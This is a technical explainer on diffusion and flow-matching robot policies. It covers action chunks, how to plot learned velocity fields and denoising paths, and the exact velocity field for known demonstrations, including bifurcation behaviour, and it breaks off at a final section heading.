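# Plotting denoising paths and learned velocity fields in robot action space

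## Action chunks, denoising and velocity fields

Diffusion policies and flow-matching policies are neural networks that control robots by turning random noise into motor commands. In robotics, a policy is any rule that determines what a robot should do next from what it senses. These networks start with a block of random numbers and shift it a little on each of several passes until it becomes a short sequence of commands. Researchers took the method from image generators, which turn noise into pictures in the same way. A sequence of commands is far smaller than a picture, so in small cases one can draw both the direction in which the network shifts every possible block of numbers and the path a particular block takes from noise to finished commands.

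### Observations, actions and chunks

An observation, o, is everything the policy receives at one moment. For π0.5, a household-robot model from Physical Intelligence, it includes camera images and the robot's own configuration (joint angles, gripper pose, torso height, base velocity). A written instruction comes with it. An action is a list of d numbers, the motor commands for one instant. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran the model on wheeled robots with two six-joint arms. The arms take 12 numbers, the grippers 2, the base 3 and the torso lift 1 or 2, so d is 18 or 19.

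Most such policies produce an action chunk, which is a sequence of H future actions predicted at once, where H is the horizon. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) traces the practice to ACT, an earlier imitation-learning method, and notes that chunks give smoother motion than single-step prediction. A chunk is a table with H rows and d columns. Written as one list, it is a single point in a space with D = H × d coordinates, where D is the chunk dimension. Denoising takes place in that space, not in the three-dimensional room where the robot moves.

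With H = 50 and d = 18, a π0.5 chunk has D = 900. The same horizon gives D = 350 for a single arm with seven commands per step, the setting in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). By comparison, the newer model in *π0.7* (2026) resizes each camera view to 448 × 448 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each view has 602,112 numbers, about 670 times as many as the π0.5 chunk.

Black and colleagues rescale every action coordinate to a range of roughly −1 to 1, so distances in a plot of this space are not in metres or radians. They also give every robot's action table the same number of columns and fill the unused ones with zeros, so the network may denoise more coordinates than the robot has motors.

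### Why the average demonstration fails

These policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times while its observations and actions are recorded, and training adjusts the network until it produces actions similar to the recorded ones for similar observations. Behaviour cloning is the plain supervised version of this method. For NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), a model that picks up and places apples, human operators used a headset to drive a humanoid robot through 402 demonstrations.

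The oldest method of imitation learning is regression. The network outputs one action per observation, and training penalises the squared distance between that action and the demonstrated one. The average of all the actions demonstrated for an observation minimises this penalty, but that average is sometimes useless. Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and half the demonstrators steered left (−1) while half steered right (+1). Outputting +1 gives a penalty of 0 for half the demonstrations and 4 for the other half, so 2 on average. Outputting 0 gives a penalty of 1 every time. Regression therefore settles on 0, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle even though nobody demonstrated that action.

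Left and right are two modes, meaning separate groups of valid actions for the same observation. Researchers disagree about how often real demonstrations contain modes this far apart. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with flow policies of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks. Flow did more than 5 per cent better on only a handful of tasks, which demand high precision. Researchers turned to generative models because of cases like the obstacle example, but the models may work well for other reasons.

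### Diffusion Policy

This line of work starts with *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Earlier researchers had tried to represent several modes with mixtures of Gaussians, with actions sorted into bins, or with a learned energy function that is low at good actions. *Diffusion Policy* instead adapted a denoising diffusion model, typically used for images, to output a sequence of robot actions and to take the observation as an extra input at every denoising pass.

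During training, the network learns to predict random noise that has been added, at a randomly chosen strength, to a demonstrated chunk. To generate a chunk, the policy starts from pure noise, then repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. For a real robot, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels and used 10 at run time, and generating a chunk took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Across 15 tasks, they reported an average improvement of 46.9 per cent over existing methods.

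The best-known picture in Diffusion Policy comes from Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. From the state shown, the robot can go round the block on either side. Diffusion Policy used both sides over repeated runs but committed to one within each run. Two rival methods leaned towards one side, and a third failed to commit to either. Generating the chunk as a whole helps the policy commit, since a policy that draws each action independently can step left and then right. The lines in the figure show the movements of the robot's tip, not the denoising that produced them.

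### Flow matching

*Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) describes flow matching as a specific instance of diffusion models, and it is the easier one to draw. Training goes as follows. Take a demonstrated chunk a and a noise sample z of the same shape, each of whose numbers comes from a standard Gaussian. Pick a flow time s between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

x_s = s·a + (1−s)·z

The mixture x_s is pure noise at s = 0 and the demonstrated chunk at s = 1, and it moves between them in a straight line at the constant velocity a − z. The network receives x_s, s and the observation o, but neither a nor z, and training penalises the squared distance between its output and a − z. The network learns a velocity field v(x, s, o) that assigns a D-dimensional vector to every partly denoised chunk x, at every flow time s and for every observation o.

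This loss is also squared error, so the network again learns an average. At a point x, the prediction that minimizes the error is the mean of a − z over all pairs of noise and demonstration whose lines pass through x at flow time s. Unlike the earlier average, this one doesn't send the robot into the obstacle, because it includes only pairs that fit the current x, and fewer demonstrations fit as s grows.

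The obstacle example shows this with H = d = 1 and demonstrations at −1 and +1. Suppose the action being denoised is at x = 0.5. At s = 0 it is pure noise and fits both demonstrations equally well, so the arrow is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, towards the useless middle. At s = 0.8 the same point could have come from +1 only with noise of −1.5, and from −1 only with noise of 6.5. Under a Gaussian, the second value is hundreds of millions of times less likely, so the arrow is now 1 − (−1.5) = 2.5. Over the remaining 0.2 of flow time, it carries the action from 0.5 to 1, which is a right turn. *Ground Your Steps* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) states that in general, under standard regularity conditions, exact integration of the exact field turns Gaussian noise into the demonstrated distribution of chunks, which here has both modes in their proper proportions.

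A real policy integrates approximately. It draws noise, sets x to it, and takes K Euler steps of size Δ = 1/K, each of which replaces

x with x + Δ·v(x, s, o)

and s with s + Δ. The successive values of x form the denoising path. Nothing random happens after the initial draw, so, as Pan and colleagues point out, the finished action is a deterministic function of the starting noise and the observation. The observation doesn't change along the way either: all ten passes that π0.5 makes for one chunk use the same one, according to *FlashVLA* (2026). Once the observation and the step size are settled, the arrows determine every path.

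Those paths usually bend, although every training line is straight. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) attributes the bending to randomly pairing noise with data, which makes training lines cross in conflicting directions that the network then averages.

Training also needn't sample all flow times evenly. Black and colleagues draw s from a distribution that favours the noisy end, and by their formula about 65 per cent of training examples fall below s = 0.5.

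### From score to velocity

Someone who wants to plot a diffusion policy next to a flow-matching one needs a common arrow. A diffusion model learns the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy actions, which points in the direction where the probability of a noisy chunk rises fastest. The noise that such a network predicts is the score on a different scale. For a fixed a, the mixture x_s is Gaussian with centre s·a and spread 1 − s, so the gradient of its log density is −z/(1−s). Averaging over the demonstrations that fit x gives

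average z = −(1−s)·score

The interpolation itself implies a − z = (x − z)/s. Take the average of both sides, substitute, and the velocity follows:

v = (x + (1−s)·score)/s

In the obstacle example, at x = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the score is 1.5/0.2 = 7.5, and the formula gives (0.5 + 1.5)/0.8 = 2.5, as before.

At s = 0 the formula breaks down into zero divided by zero. The score of pure noise is −x whatever the demonstrations were, so it points at the origin and holds no information about the task, whereas the velocity at s = 0 already points at the average demonstration. Score plots and velocity plots of one and the same policy therefore look different, most of all near the noise end. (Later in flow time the ideal velocity points at the posterior mean, the average clean chunk compatible with the current noisy one.)

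Diffusion models generally mix action and noise in other proportions, say α·a + σ·z. Dividing that mixture by α + σ gives a point x on the straight interpolation at s = α/(α+σ), and the network's noise prediction can then replace z in (x − z)/s without rescaling. This conversion gives only the arrows. The original Diffusion Policy sampler adds fresh noise at each pass, so its paths jitter around the ones the arrows would trace. Chi and colleagues note that this noise lets a sample move from one mode to another on the way.

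### Flow time and execution time

Flow time is unrelated to the time in which the robot moves, but the two are easy to confuse because people use "trajectory" for a curve over either one.

π0.5 sends commands at 50 Hz, so its chunk of 50 actions covers one second of motion. It makes that chunk in ten denoising steps. The first step takes s from 0 to 0.1 and changes all 50 rows of the table together, the command for the next instant as much as the command for a second from now. The robot executes none of the intermediate versions. Only when s reaches 1 does it start to read the table from the top, one row every 20 milliseconds. *π0* (2024), the description of the model's predecessor, keeps the two clocks apart in its notation, with subscripts for robot timesteps and superscripts for flow-matching timesteps.

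A denoising path of π0.5 has eleven points, including the initial noise, and each point represents one second of planned motion. The robot's trajectory has fifty points, each representing a single instant. All fifty come from the last point of the denoising path, so a sharp bend in that path does not necessarily make the arm swerve.

Robots often discard the end of a chunk. In the π0.7 experiments, they executed 15 or 25 of the 50 actions, which took 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at 50 Hz, before switching to a chunk generated from a newer observation. Each new observation changes the velocity field, so a plot of the field applies to only one moment of the task. Inference also takes time. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports 39.9 milliseconds for one complete inference on a computer small enough to mount on the robot.

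### Current policies

Many current general-purpose robot models generate actions by flow matching, including π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) designed their model to train on a single graphics card. GR00T N1.7 is a humanoid-robot model with 3 billion parameters that NVIDIA (2026) released in April. NVIDIA's description of a surgical variant, *GR00T-H-N1.7*, gives the same method as above, in which training mixes clean actions with Gaussian noise, and at run time the policy starts from noise and follows its own velocity predictions. Yang and colleagues report that π0.5 takes ten denoising steps by default and GR00T N1.7 takes four. π0.7 takes five.

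All of these are vision-language-action models. A large pretrained network processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller one, often called the action expert, predicts the velocity. In π0.5, the expert has 300 million parameters. This split makes plotting easier because the large network needs to process each observation only once, and the expert can then compute the velocity for each arrow in the plot.

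NVIDIA has since announced a successor, GR00T 2, which predicts video of the next few seconds along with the movements. Infobae reported in November 2026 that the company would release the weights that December (*Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer*, 2026).

Anyone using the published formulas should check the signs first. The π0.5 and SmolVLA papers put the finished action at flow time 1 but give the training target as noise minus action, which is the negative of the derivative of their own interpolation. Yang and colleagues note that the released π0.5 code runs from noise at time 1 to action at time 0, and in that direction noise minus action is correct. *SnapFlow* (2026) writes out this reversed version in full. Replacing its time t with 1 − s and reversing every arrow puts the action at time 1.

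## How to plot a field or a path in one, two or three dimensions

A velocity field has an arrow for every combination of action chunk, flow time and observation, so a plot has to fix some of these inputs. If the chunk dimension D is 1, 2 or 3, fixing the observation and flow time is enough, and the plot still includes every motor command. Policies this small are mostly test cases that choose one action at a time (H = 1), such as a point on a table or a push in some direction. Larger chunks need slices or projections, which lose information.

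### The procedure

The steps below are for D = 2.

1. Fix the observation. If a large network processes the camera images, run it once and keep its output for all later steps.
2. Fix a flow time s. The values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 make a usable series.
3. Lay a grid over the actions and evaluate the network at every grid point. Let each axis run from about −3 to 3. Finished actions lie roughly between −1 and 1, but the starting noise spreads wider, and 99.7 per cent of its values fall within 3 of zero.
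4. Draw the output at each grid point as an arrow, or have the plotting software draw streamlines, which are curves that follow the arrows of that one picture. Keep the same arrow scale for the whole series, or show speed by colour.
5. Draw a few hundred noise samples and integrate each one with the number of steps the policy takes on the robot. Save every intermediate action.
6. Draw each saved sequence as a line over the arrows, mark its endpoint, and colour the line by the mode in which it ends.
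7. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other flow times. The paths stay the same, but on each new snapshot put a dot where every path is at that flow time. Only the arrows near the dots affect the samples.

A diffusion network needs one extra step, the conversion of its noise prediction into a velocity.

With D = 1, a single plot can show the whole field and all the paths, with flow time s on the horizontal axis and the action on the vertical axis. With D = 3, the arrows hide one another, and an animation over s is usually easier to read than a printed series of plots.

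A grid with G points per axis needs G^D network evaluations per snapshot, and N paths of K steps need N × K. At a spacing of 0.3, G is 21, so a snapshot needs 441 evaluations for D = 2 and 9,261 for D = 3, while 200 paths of ten steps need 2,000 for any D. Graphics cards process many samples at once, so running time grows much more slowly than these counts. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small policy with 50 denoising steps took 63.1 milliseconds to produce one action and 86.5 milliseconds to draw 100 actions and pick the most likely one.

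The caption should say how the paths were made. *Where Should Action Generation Begin?* (2026) lists three ingredients of a generated action: the distribution of starting points, the velocity field and the integration scheme. A path depends on all three, while a snapshot of arrows depends only on the field. Not every policy starts from Gaussian noise. In *VITA* (2025), the paths start from encoded camera images, so step 5 has to sample its starting points from those encodings.

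Overlays get crowded because the noise covers the same region as the actions. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) plots paths for 512 items projected onto a plane and shifts the noise left by an offset that shrinks to zero at the last step. The offset makes the paths easier to follow, but part of their rightward movement is an artefact of the plot.

### Streamlines are not paths

The most common mistake is to read a snapshot's streamlines as the paths that samples follow. A streamline shows the path an action would take if the field stayed fixed at that flow time, but the field changes at every step.

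Ageev, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFlow*, give the exact field for two equally common modes of adjustable width. If the width shrinks to zero and the modes sit at −1 and +1, their formula describes the earlier obstacle example:

v = (tanh(s·x/(1−s)²) − x)/(1−s)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. At s = 0 the formula reduces to v = −x, so every arrow in that snapshot points at 0, the action that steers into the obstacle, and every streamline ends there. But only a path that starts at exactly 0 ends at 0. An action that starts at 0.5 drifts inwards to about 0.37 by s = 0.4, then turns and ends at +1. Up to s ≈ 0.38, the field has a single resting point at 0. After that, the arrows lead away from 0 towards two resting points, which move outwards to −1 and +1.

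Late snapshots can mislead too. Suppose three quarters of the demonstrators steer right. All starting noise above −0.67 then ends at +1, because a quarter of a Gaussian lies below that value. But in the snapshot for s = 0.8, the streamlines separate at about −0.03. A reader who mistook that point for the border between the two basins would assign a good part of the starting noise to the wrong side.

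A snapshot is still useful because it includes regions that no sample visited, so it can show where the network would send an action that ended up there. A path overlay covers only the visited regions, but it shows when paths separate and how sharply they bend.

Paths in a two-dimensional overlay can cross without any error, because two samples can pass through the same point at different flow times. If flow time has its own axis, paths of a smooth field can't cross, so any crossing comes from integration steps that are too large.

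### Samplers that add noise

All of this assumes deterministic sampling. Pearce and colleagues, like Chi and colleagues, use a sampler that adds fresh noise along the way, so the same starting point can end in different modes. Colouring the starting points by their endpoints then means little. Running the sampler many times from one starting point and drawing the resulting fan of paths is more informative.

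At the noisy end of a random denoising process, arrows that show only the drift wrongly suggest that the samples as a whole contract. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) write this process in *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* as a drift of a + 2·score plus noise, where a is the partly denoised action in the diffusion model's own scaling. The deterministic process with the same distribution at every moment has the velocity a + score. At the noisy end the score is −a, so the deterministic velocity is zero, while the drift is −a and points towards the origin. The added noise spreads the samples out again and cancels this pull.

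A deterministic sampler avoids both problems and can use the same trained network. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) evaluates its diffusion policies with one such sampler, DDIM. If the robot runs the noisy sampler instead, the plotted DDIM paths are not the ones that produced its actions.

### Rescaled and squashed axes

Rescaling the actions changes both the angles and the distances in a plot. Suppose one command moves the gripper sideways over a range of 0.4 metres and another opens it over a range of 0.08 metres. If both ranges are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, one unit means 20 centimetres on the first axis and 4 on the second. An arrow at 45 degrees in this plot would be at about 11 degrees if both axes were in metres. Two modes may look equally far apart along both axes even though the sideways gap is five times as wide.

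Such a rescaling keeps straight lines straight, but the squashing functions common in reinforcement learning do not. Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints*, run the flow in an unbounded space and pass only its final point through tanh, to keep the action within the robot's limits. Final points at 2 and 3 then become actions of 0.964 and 0.995, which nearly overlap on a plot.

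Squashing can create modes. A standard Gaussian has one peak, but after tanh it has two, near −0.96 and +0.96, each almost twice as high as the density in the middle. Modes should therefore be counted before squashing. Clipping, the cruder alternative, puts every out-of-range endpoint exactly on the edge of the plot, where together they can look like an extra mode.

### Plots of endpoints

Many published figures show only where samples end, without the field or the paths. A scatter plot of endpoints for one observation estimates the policy's action distribution. It takes little compute and works for any policy, including those with no velocity field.

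Pearce and colleagues drew such clouds for a simulated arcade claw machine, in which the policy receives a picture of some toys and outputs a point to grab. The action has two coordinates, so they could plot the samples over the picture. Regression produced a single average point. A policy that chose the two coordinates independently put some points where there was no toy. The diffusion model reproduced the shape of the valid regions, apart from a few stray points. These disappeared when the researchers repeated the last denoising step several times. Both modes remained, but the points within each became less varied, so the spread of an endpoint cloud depends on the sampler as well as the network.

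Evaluating a learned function on a grid can explain patterns in the sampled endpoints. In the same experiments, samples from a rival method based on a learned energy function broke up into odd segments. Pearce and colleagues then evaluated the energy over the whole action space and found halos around the edges of the toys, which explained the segments.

Pearce and colleagues' best-known plots come from a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm does subtasks such as opening a microwave, moving a kettle and turning on burners. People had demonstrated these subtasks in varying orders. Each action consists of nine numerical commands, so a grid with 21 points per axis would need about 794 billion evaluations. Pearce and colleagues instead drew 200 actions from the policy at each step of a run, which took 10,000 evaluations per step, and plotted them in a scatter matrix, which has a small plot for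 every pair of commands.

At the start of the run, some commands had two clusters, one for reaching towards the kettle and one for the microwave. By step 11, the arm was moving towards the kettle and the clusters had merged into one. At step 27, while the gripper closed on the handle, commands 8 and 9 varied together. At step 87, the kettle was in place and the robot had to choose its next subtask, and two clusters appeared again, in commands 1 and 4. At step 96, the robot was moving towards the bottom burner and there was one cluster again.

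So the choice of observation in step 1 of the procedure matters a lot. A plot from step 11 alone would have suggested a policy with only one mode. The figure can't be used to estimate how often the policy has more than one mode, since the researchers picked its six moments by hand from a single run. It also shows commands only two at a time, so clusters that differ only in a combination of three or more commands can overlap in every panel.

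### Chunks drawn in the workspace

Longer chunks are easiest to read as curves in the space where the robot moves. Each curve joins the gripper positions in order. If the commands are displacements, their running sum gives the positions. If they are joint angles, one can compute the gripper's position for each row from the geometry of the arm. One can then lay the curves for, say, fifty chunks over the camera image.

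Such a drawing shows the finished motion. Each curve is one point in chunk space, so fifty curves plot fifty endpoints. The drawing doesn't show how the noise turned into each chunk or what the network would do to a neighbouring chunk. One can also draw the half-denoised chunks, which begin as scribbles and smooth out as s grows.

The curve also omits speed and any command that doesn't move the gripper through space, such as opening it. Two chunks that follow the same route at different speeds therefore give the same curve, although they may be far apart in chunk space.

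Drawings of whole runs look similar but support weaker conclusions. A run consists of many decisions, and small random differences can grow from one to the next. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) has a constructed example in which each action comes from a single Gaussian, yet 128 runs from the same starting place split into two streams around an obstacle. Two routes in the workspace therefore don't prove that the policy had two modes at any one observation. Showing that requires fixing the observation and sampling actions from the policy there.

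### The multi-goal test

A popular test, which goes back to work by Haarnoja and colleagues in 2017, includes an observation at which the action distribution should have several modes. A point moves on a plane with goals placed symmetrically around the centre, and its action is a push with two components. At the centre all the goals are equally near, so a good policy should spread its actions over all of them. A policy limited to one Gaussian tends to average the opposite directions and leave the point at the centre. Positions like this, where several directions are equally good, are called saddle points.

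In the version that Yang and colleagues used in 2023, four goals lie 5 units from the centre. They drew the policy's actions as arrows at 49 positions. The axes show the position of the moving point, and each arrow is a finished action, so these figures are not plots of a velocity field, though they are easy to mistake for them. In these plots, the diffusion policy covered all four directions, while three older reinforcement-learning algorithms did not.

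Liu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization*, plotted where the first action takes the point from each of three saddle points. Their policy, which generates actions by flow matching, produced separate clusters, while a Gaussian policy barely moved the point. At the centre, the reward was −41.80 for the Gaussian policy and −11.94 for theirs. Fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the actions confirmed that there was always more than one mode, but not that each goal had its own mode. Because the plot shows only first actions from a fixed position, it avoids the ambiguity of whole runs. With D = 2, one could also draw the full denoising field at the same position.

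Ageev and colleagues use a score instead of a plot. They compute the share of the four goals that a policy is expected to reach at least once in four attempts. A policy that always reaches the same goal scores 0.25, and one that always succeeds and spreads its attempts evenly over all four goals scores 0.684, the maximum. Their own policy scored 0.671 in the easiest variant. Different policies can get the same intermediate score. A policy that always succeeds but divides its attempts evenly between two goals scores 0.47, as does one that spreads them evenly over four but fails 41 per cent of the time. Distinguishing the two requires a plot or the separate success rates.

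*PolicyFlow* (2026) places six goals on a circle. *FLAG* (2026) freezes the function that rates actions, so the correct distribution is known and the plotted actions can be compared with it. In *TeamFlowRL* (2026), three agents must cover three landmarks, and there are six ways to assign agents to landmarks. In 64 runs from one starting scene, the agents used one assignment 35 times and another 28 times, and left a landmark uncovered once.

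Whether a policy should spread over the goals depends on how it was trained. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the standard reward objective does not reward variety, so a policy that always heads for the same one of four equally good goals earns as much as one that reaches all four. Collapse onto one goal is a fault only if the training objective rewards variety or the demonstrations contain all the goals. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* first trains a policy to imitate demonstrations from a noisy expert with four corner goals, then continues training on reward. It assigns each run to the goal it reaches to check whether any goal has been lost.

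## The exact velocity field for a known set of demonstrations

If the demonstrated chunks for an observation are known, one can calculate the field that perfect training would produce, without a network. A plot of this exact field is a reference for judging a plot of a trained policy's field. The formulas below assume a fixed observation o and omit it from the notation.

### The posterior-mean formula

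If a point x on the training mixture x_s = s·a + (1−s)·z came from the chunk a, the noise must have been (x − s·a)/(1−s). The velocity of that training line is then

a − z = (a − x)/(1−s)

The exact field averages this velocity over all compatible chunks. Since x and s are the same for all of them, only a needs averaging:

v(x, s) = (E[a | x_s = x] − x)/(1−s)

Each arrow points from x toward the posterior mean, E[a | x_s = x], and its length is the speed needed to cover that distance in the remaining flow time. The path usually doesn't reach that point, because the posterior mean moves as s grows and x changes.

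For a finite set of demonstrations a₁ to a_N, the posterior mean is a weighted average of them. Given a_i, the point x is Gaussian with centre s·a_i and spread 1−s, so the weight of a_i is proportional to

exp(−|x − s·a_i|²/(2(1−s)²))

Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. This operation is called a softmax. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, trace the formula through several earlier works. Computing one arrow requires calculating N distances but no training. If some demonstrations are more common than others, each weight gets an extra factor for that demonstration's share.

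At s = 0 the distances don't depend on the demonstrations, so every arrow points at their plain average. As s approaches 1, nearly all the weight goes to the demonstration nearest to x. In between, the posterior mean stays inside the region the demonstrations span. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* that paths move towards this region and never leave it once inside.

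### One demonstration

With a single demonstration a*, the posterior mean is a* everywhere and at all flow times. The field is v = (a* − x)/(1−s), a single sink. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, integrate it to get

x(s) = a* + (1−s)(z − a*)

Every path is a straight line from its noise to a*, with constant velocity. With a* = 1 and noise −0.5, the velocity is 1.5 throughout. At s = 0.5 the path has reached 0.25, and the arrow there is (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5. But at a fixed position the arrows get longer as s grows, because a sample still there has less time left to reach a*. A series of snapshots therefore seems to show the field speeding up, although no sample accelerates.

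Two camera images are almost never identical, so a real dataset has one demonstrated chunk per observation, and the exact field at any recorded observation has a single sink. The cases with several demonstrations represent groups of observations so similar that a trained network gives nearly the same output for all of them.

Part of a chunk can also move in a straight line. For example, if all demonstrations keep the gripper closed, the gripper coordinates go straight to their common value while the other coordinates follow bent paths.

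### Two equally likely actions

In the obstacle example the demonstrations are −1 and +1, in equal numbers. At a point x and flow time s, the softmax makes +1 more likely than −1 by a factor of exp(2s·x/(1−s)²). The average of the two is then

E[a | x_s = x] = tanh(s·x/(1−s)²)

Substituting this into the general formula gives the field that Ageev and colleagues stated. The table lists its values at three flow times. At negative x, the field has the same magnitude but the opposite sign.

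| Flow time s | v at x = 0.1 | v at x = 0.5 | v at x = 1 | v at x = 1.5 | Resting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.09 | −0.43 | −0.87 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.52 | −0.07 | −1.01 | 0 (unstable), ±0.96 |
| 0.8 | 4.32 | 2.50 | 0.00 | −2.50 | 0 (unstable), ±1.00 |

At s = 0.2, all points move inwards. At s = 0.5, points near the middle move outwards, while points beyond 0.96 still move inwards. By s = 0.8, the arrow at 0.1 is longer than the one at 0.5 because a point at 0.1 has further to go to reach +1 in the same time.

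Near the midpoint, x = 0, tanh is almost a straight line, so the posterior mean is about s·x/(1−s)². The arrows point inwards while this is closer to zero than x is. They reverse when s exceeds (1−s)², at s = (3−√5)/2 ≈ 0.38, and neighbouring paths on either side of the midpoint then move apart.

A small gap between two such paths has, by flow time s, changed by the factor

(1−s)·exp(s²/(2(1−s)²))

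The gap shrinks to about 75 per cent of its original width at s = 0.38 and returns to its original width at about s = 0.56. It then grows quickly, to 4.6 times its original width at s = 0.7 and, as long as it remains small, to about 600 times at s = 0.8.

The arrows near the midpoint start to point outwards before the density of noisy actions splits into two peaks. At flow time s, the density is the sum of two Gaussians with centres at −s and +s and standard deviation 1−s, which has two peaks only if s > 1−s, or s > 0.5. Between s = 0.38 and s = 0.5, the density still has a single peak in the middle, but the arrows there already point outwards. The score always points towards higher density, so in this interval it points inwards, and score and velocity plots of the same policy have opposite arrows near the midpoint. At s = 0.45 and x = 0.1, for instance, the velocity is +0.09 and the score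 is −0.11.

### The noise already fixes the outcome

By symmetry the velocity at x = 0 is always zero, so a path that starts at 0 stays there, and no other path can cross it. All positive noise therefore ends at +1 and all negative noise at −1.

The same argument works for any set of one-dimensional actions. Because paths never cross, they keep their order, so a sample at the 30th percentile of the noise ends at the 30th percentile of the actions. *Unified Continuous Generative Models* (2025) proves this for diffusion models whose data have a density. According to *Optimal transport of measures via autonomous vector fields* (2024), only one order-preserving map turns a given starting distribution into a given final one, so different schedules take the same noise to the same action by different routes.

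If 80 per cent of the demonstrators steer right and 20 per cent steer left, the boundary between the basins is the 20th percentile of the noise, z ≈ −0.84. The posterior mean becomes tanh(s·x/(1−s)² + 0.69), where 0.69 is half the logarithm of 80/20. At s = 0 it equals 0.6, the average demonstration, and every arrow points towards that value. A sample that starts at −1 first moves right, reaching about −0.32 shortly before s = 0.6, then turns back and ends at −1. Over the first half of its path, it looks like a sample heading for the right-hand mode.

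A path does not always end at the demonstration nearest to its starting noise. If the two equally common actions are 0 and 1 instead, a noise value of 0.3 is closer to 0 but ends at 1, because it lies above the median of the noise.

Percentiles have no direct counterpart in longer chunks. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that in more than one dimension, the map from noise to data is generally not the optimal-transport map, which moves samples by the smallest total squared distance. With only two demonstrated chunks, however, the one-dimensional result holds for any D. The field behaves like the example above along the line joining the two chunks, and the motion is straight in all directions perpendicular to that line. If the chunks are equally common, the sign of the noise along the line determines the endpoint, and the other D − 1 noise directions do not affect it.

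### Bifurcation and symmetry breaking

A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting points as a parameter varies. Here the parameter is flow time s, and the change from one stable resting point to two at s ≈ 0.38 is called a pitchfork bifurcation. The two new points move apart quickly, reaching ±0.53 by s = 0.4.

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analyses the same two-point example for a diffusion sampler that adds fresh noise. It compares the bifurcation to spontaneous symmetry breaking in physics, where the laws favour no direction but a cooling magnet ends up magnetised in one. Similarly, the field for −1 and +1 and the set of all paths are mirror-symmetric about 0 at every flow time, but each path ends on one side.

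Raya and Ambrogioni concluded that, with their sampler, the endpoint depends almost entirely on the random fluctuations around the critical time. Earlier fluctuations die out because the drift pulls samples back to the centre, and later ones are too weak to move a sample to the other side. With the deterministic sampler, the endpoint depends entirely on the starting noise. Both can be true of the same trained network, so a claim about when a policy's endpoint is determined must specify the sampler.

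The critical time also depends on such choices. Raya and Ambrogioni's critical point has the same signal-to-noise ratio as s ≈ 0.46. In the coordinates x/s, which undo the shrinking of the demonstrations, the deterministic paths start to separate at s = 0.5. The values differ for the same two demonstrations because the scale used to measure separation changes with s, and because added noise requires a different drift.

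Raya and Ambrogioni also tested trained image models. If samples approach the centre almost linearly before the bifurcation, a sampler should be able to skip that phase and start late from a suitable Gaussian. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, starting late reduced the distance from 44.61 to 26.36 for a deterministic sampler with five steps. Quality fell sharply when generation started after a certain point. This fits a bifurcation, although the scores don't show the paths splitting.

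Ambrogioni (2023) later extended the theory in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models*, showing that the resting points of the two-point model obey the same equation as a simple model of a magnet. Just after the critical time, their distance from the centre grows as the square root of the time elapsed since then, which explains the jump to ±0.53. At the critical time, the system's response to a small push becomes infinite. Ambrogioni conjectures that the diversity of the samples depends on simulating the process accurately around this time.

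The pitchfork is a special case. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds one for two equally weighted groups of data, but the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the typical split as a fold, in which a stable and an unstable resting point appear together, away from the existing one. The 80/20 example has a fold. At first its only resting point is at 0.6, and this point moves towards +1. At s ≈ 0.52 a new pair appears near −0.74, and its stable point moves to −1 while its unstable point moves to 0. Snapshots from the first half of flow time therefore show no resting point for the left-hand mode, even though a fifth of the samples will end there, so a missing stable resting point in an early snapshot is not evidence of mode collapse.

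Paths separate earlier when the demonstrations are farther apart. For two demonstrations a distance 2r apart, paths begin to separate when (1−s)² = r²·s, and the density becomes two-peaked at s = 1/(1+r). These times are 0.04 and 0.17 for r = 5, and 0.90 and 0.91 for r = 0.1. If a set of demonstrations has two routes with small variations within each, the paths therefore split first by route and much later by variation.

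Biroli and Mézard (2026), in *Some remarks on the connection between generative diffusion and optimal transport*, studied two broad modes whose distance grows with the square root of the dimension. Plotted against flow time, the paths start as one bundle and split into two branches, and the split moves closer to the noisy end as the dimension grows. They call this split speciation and distinguish it from a later collapse, when each path converges to a single training example. For curved spaces, including the circle of angles of a freely turning joint, *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) places the approximate bifurcation on the shortest path between the centres of the two modes.

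### The Jacobian and the remaining possible actions

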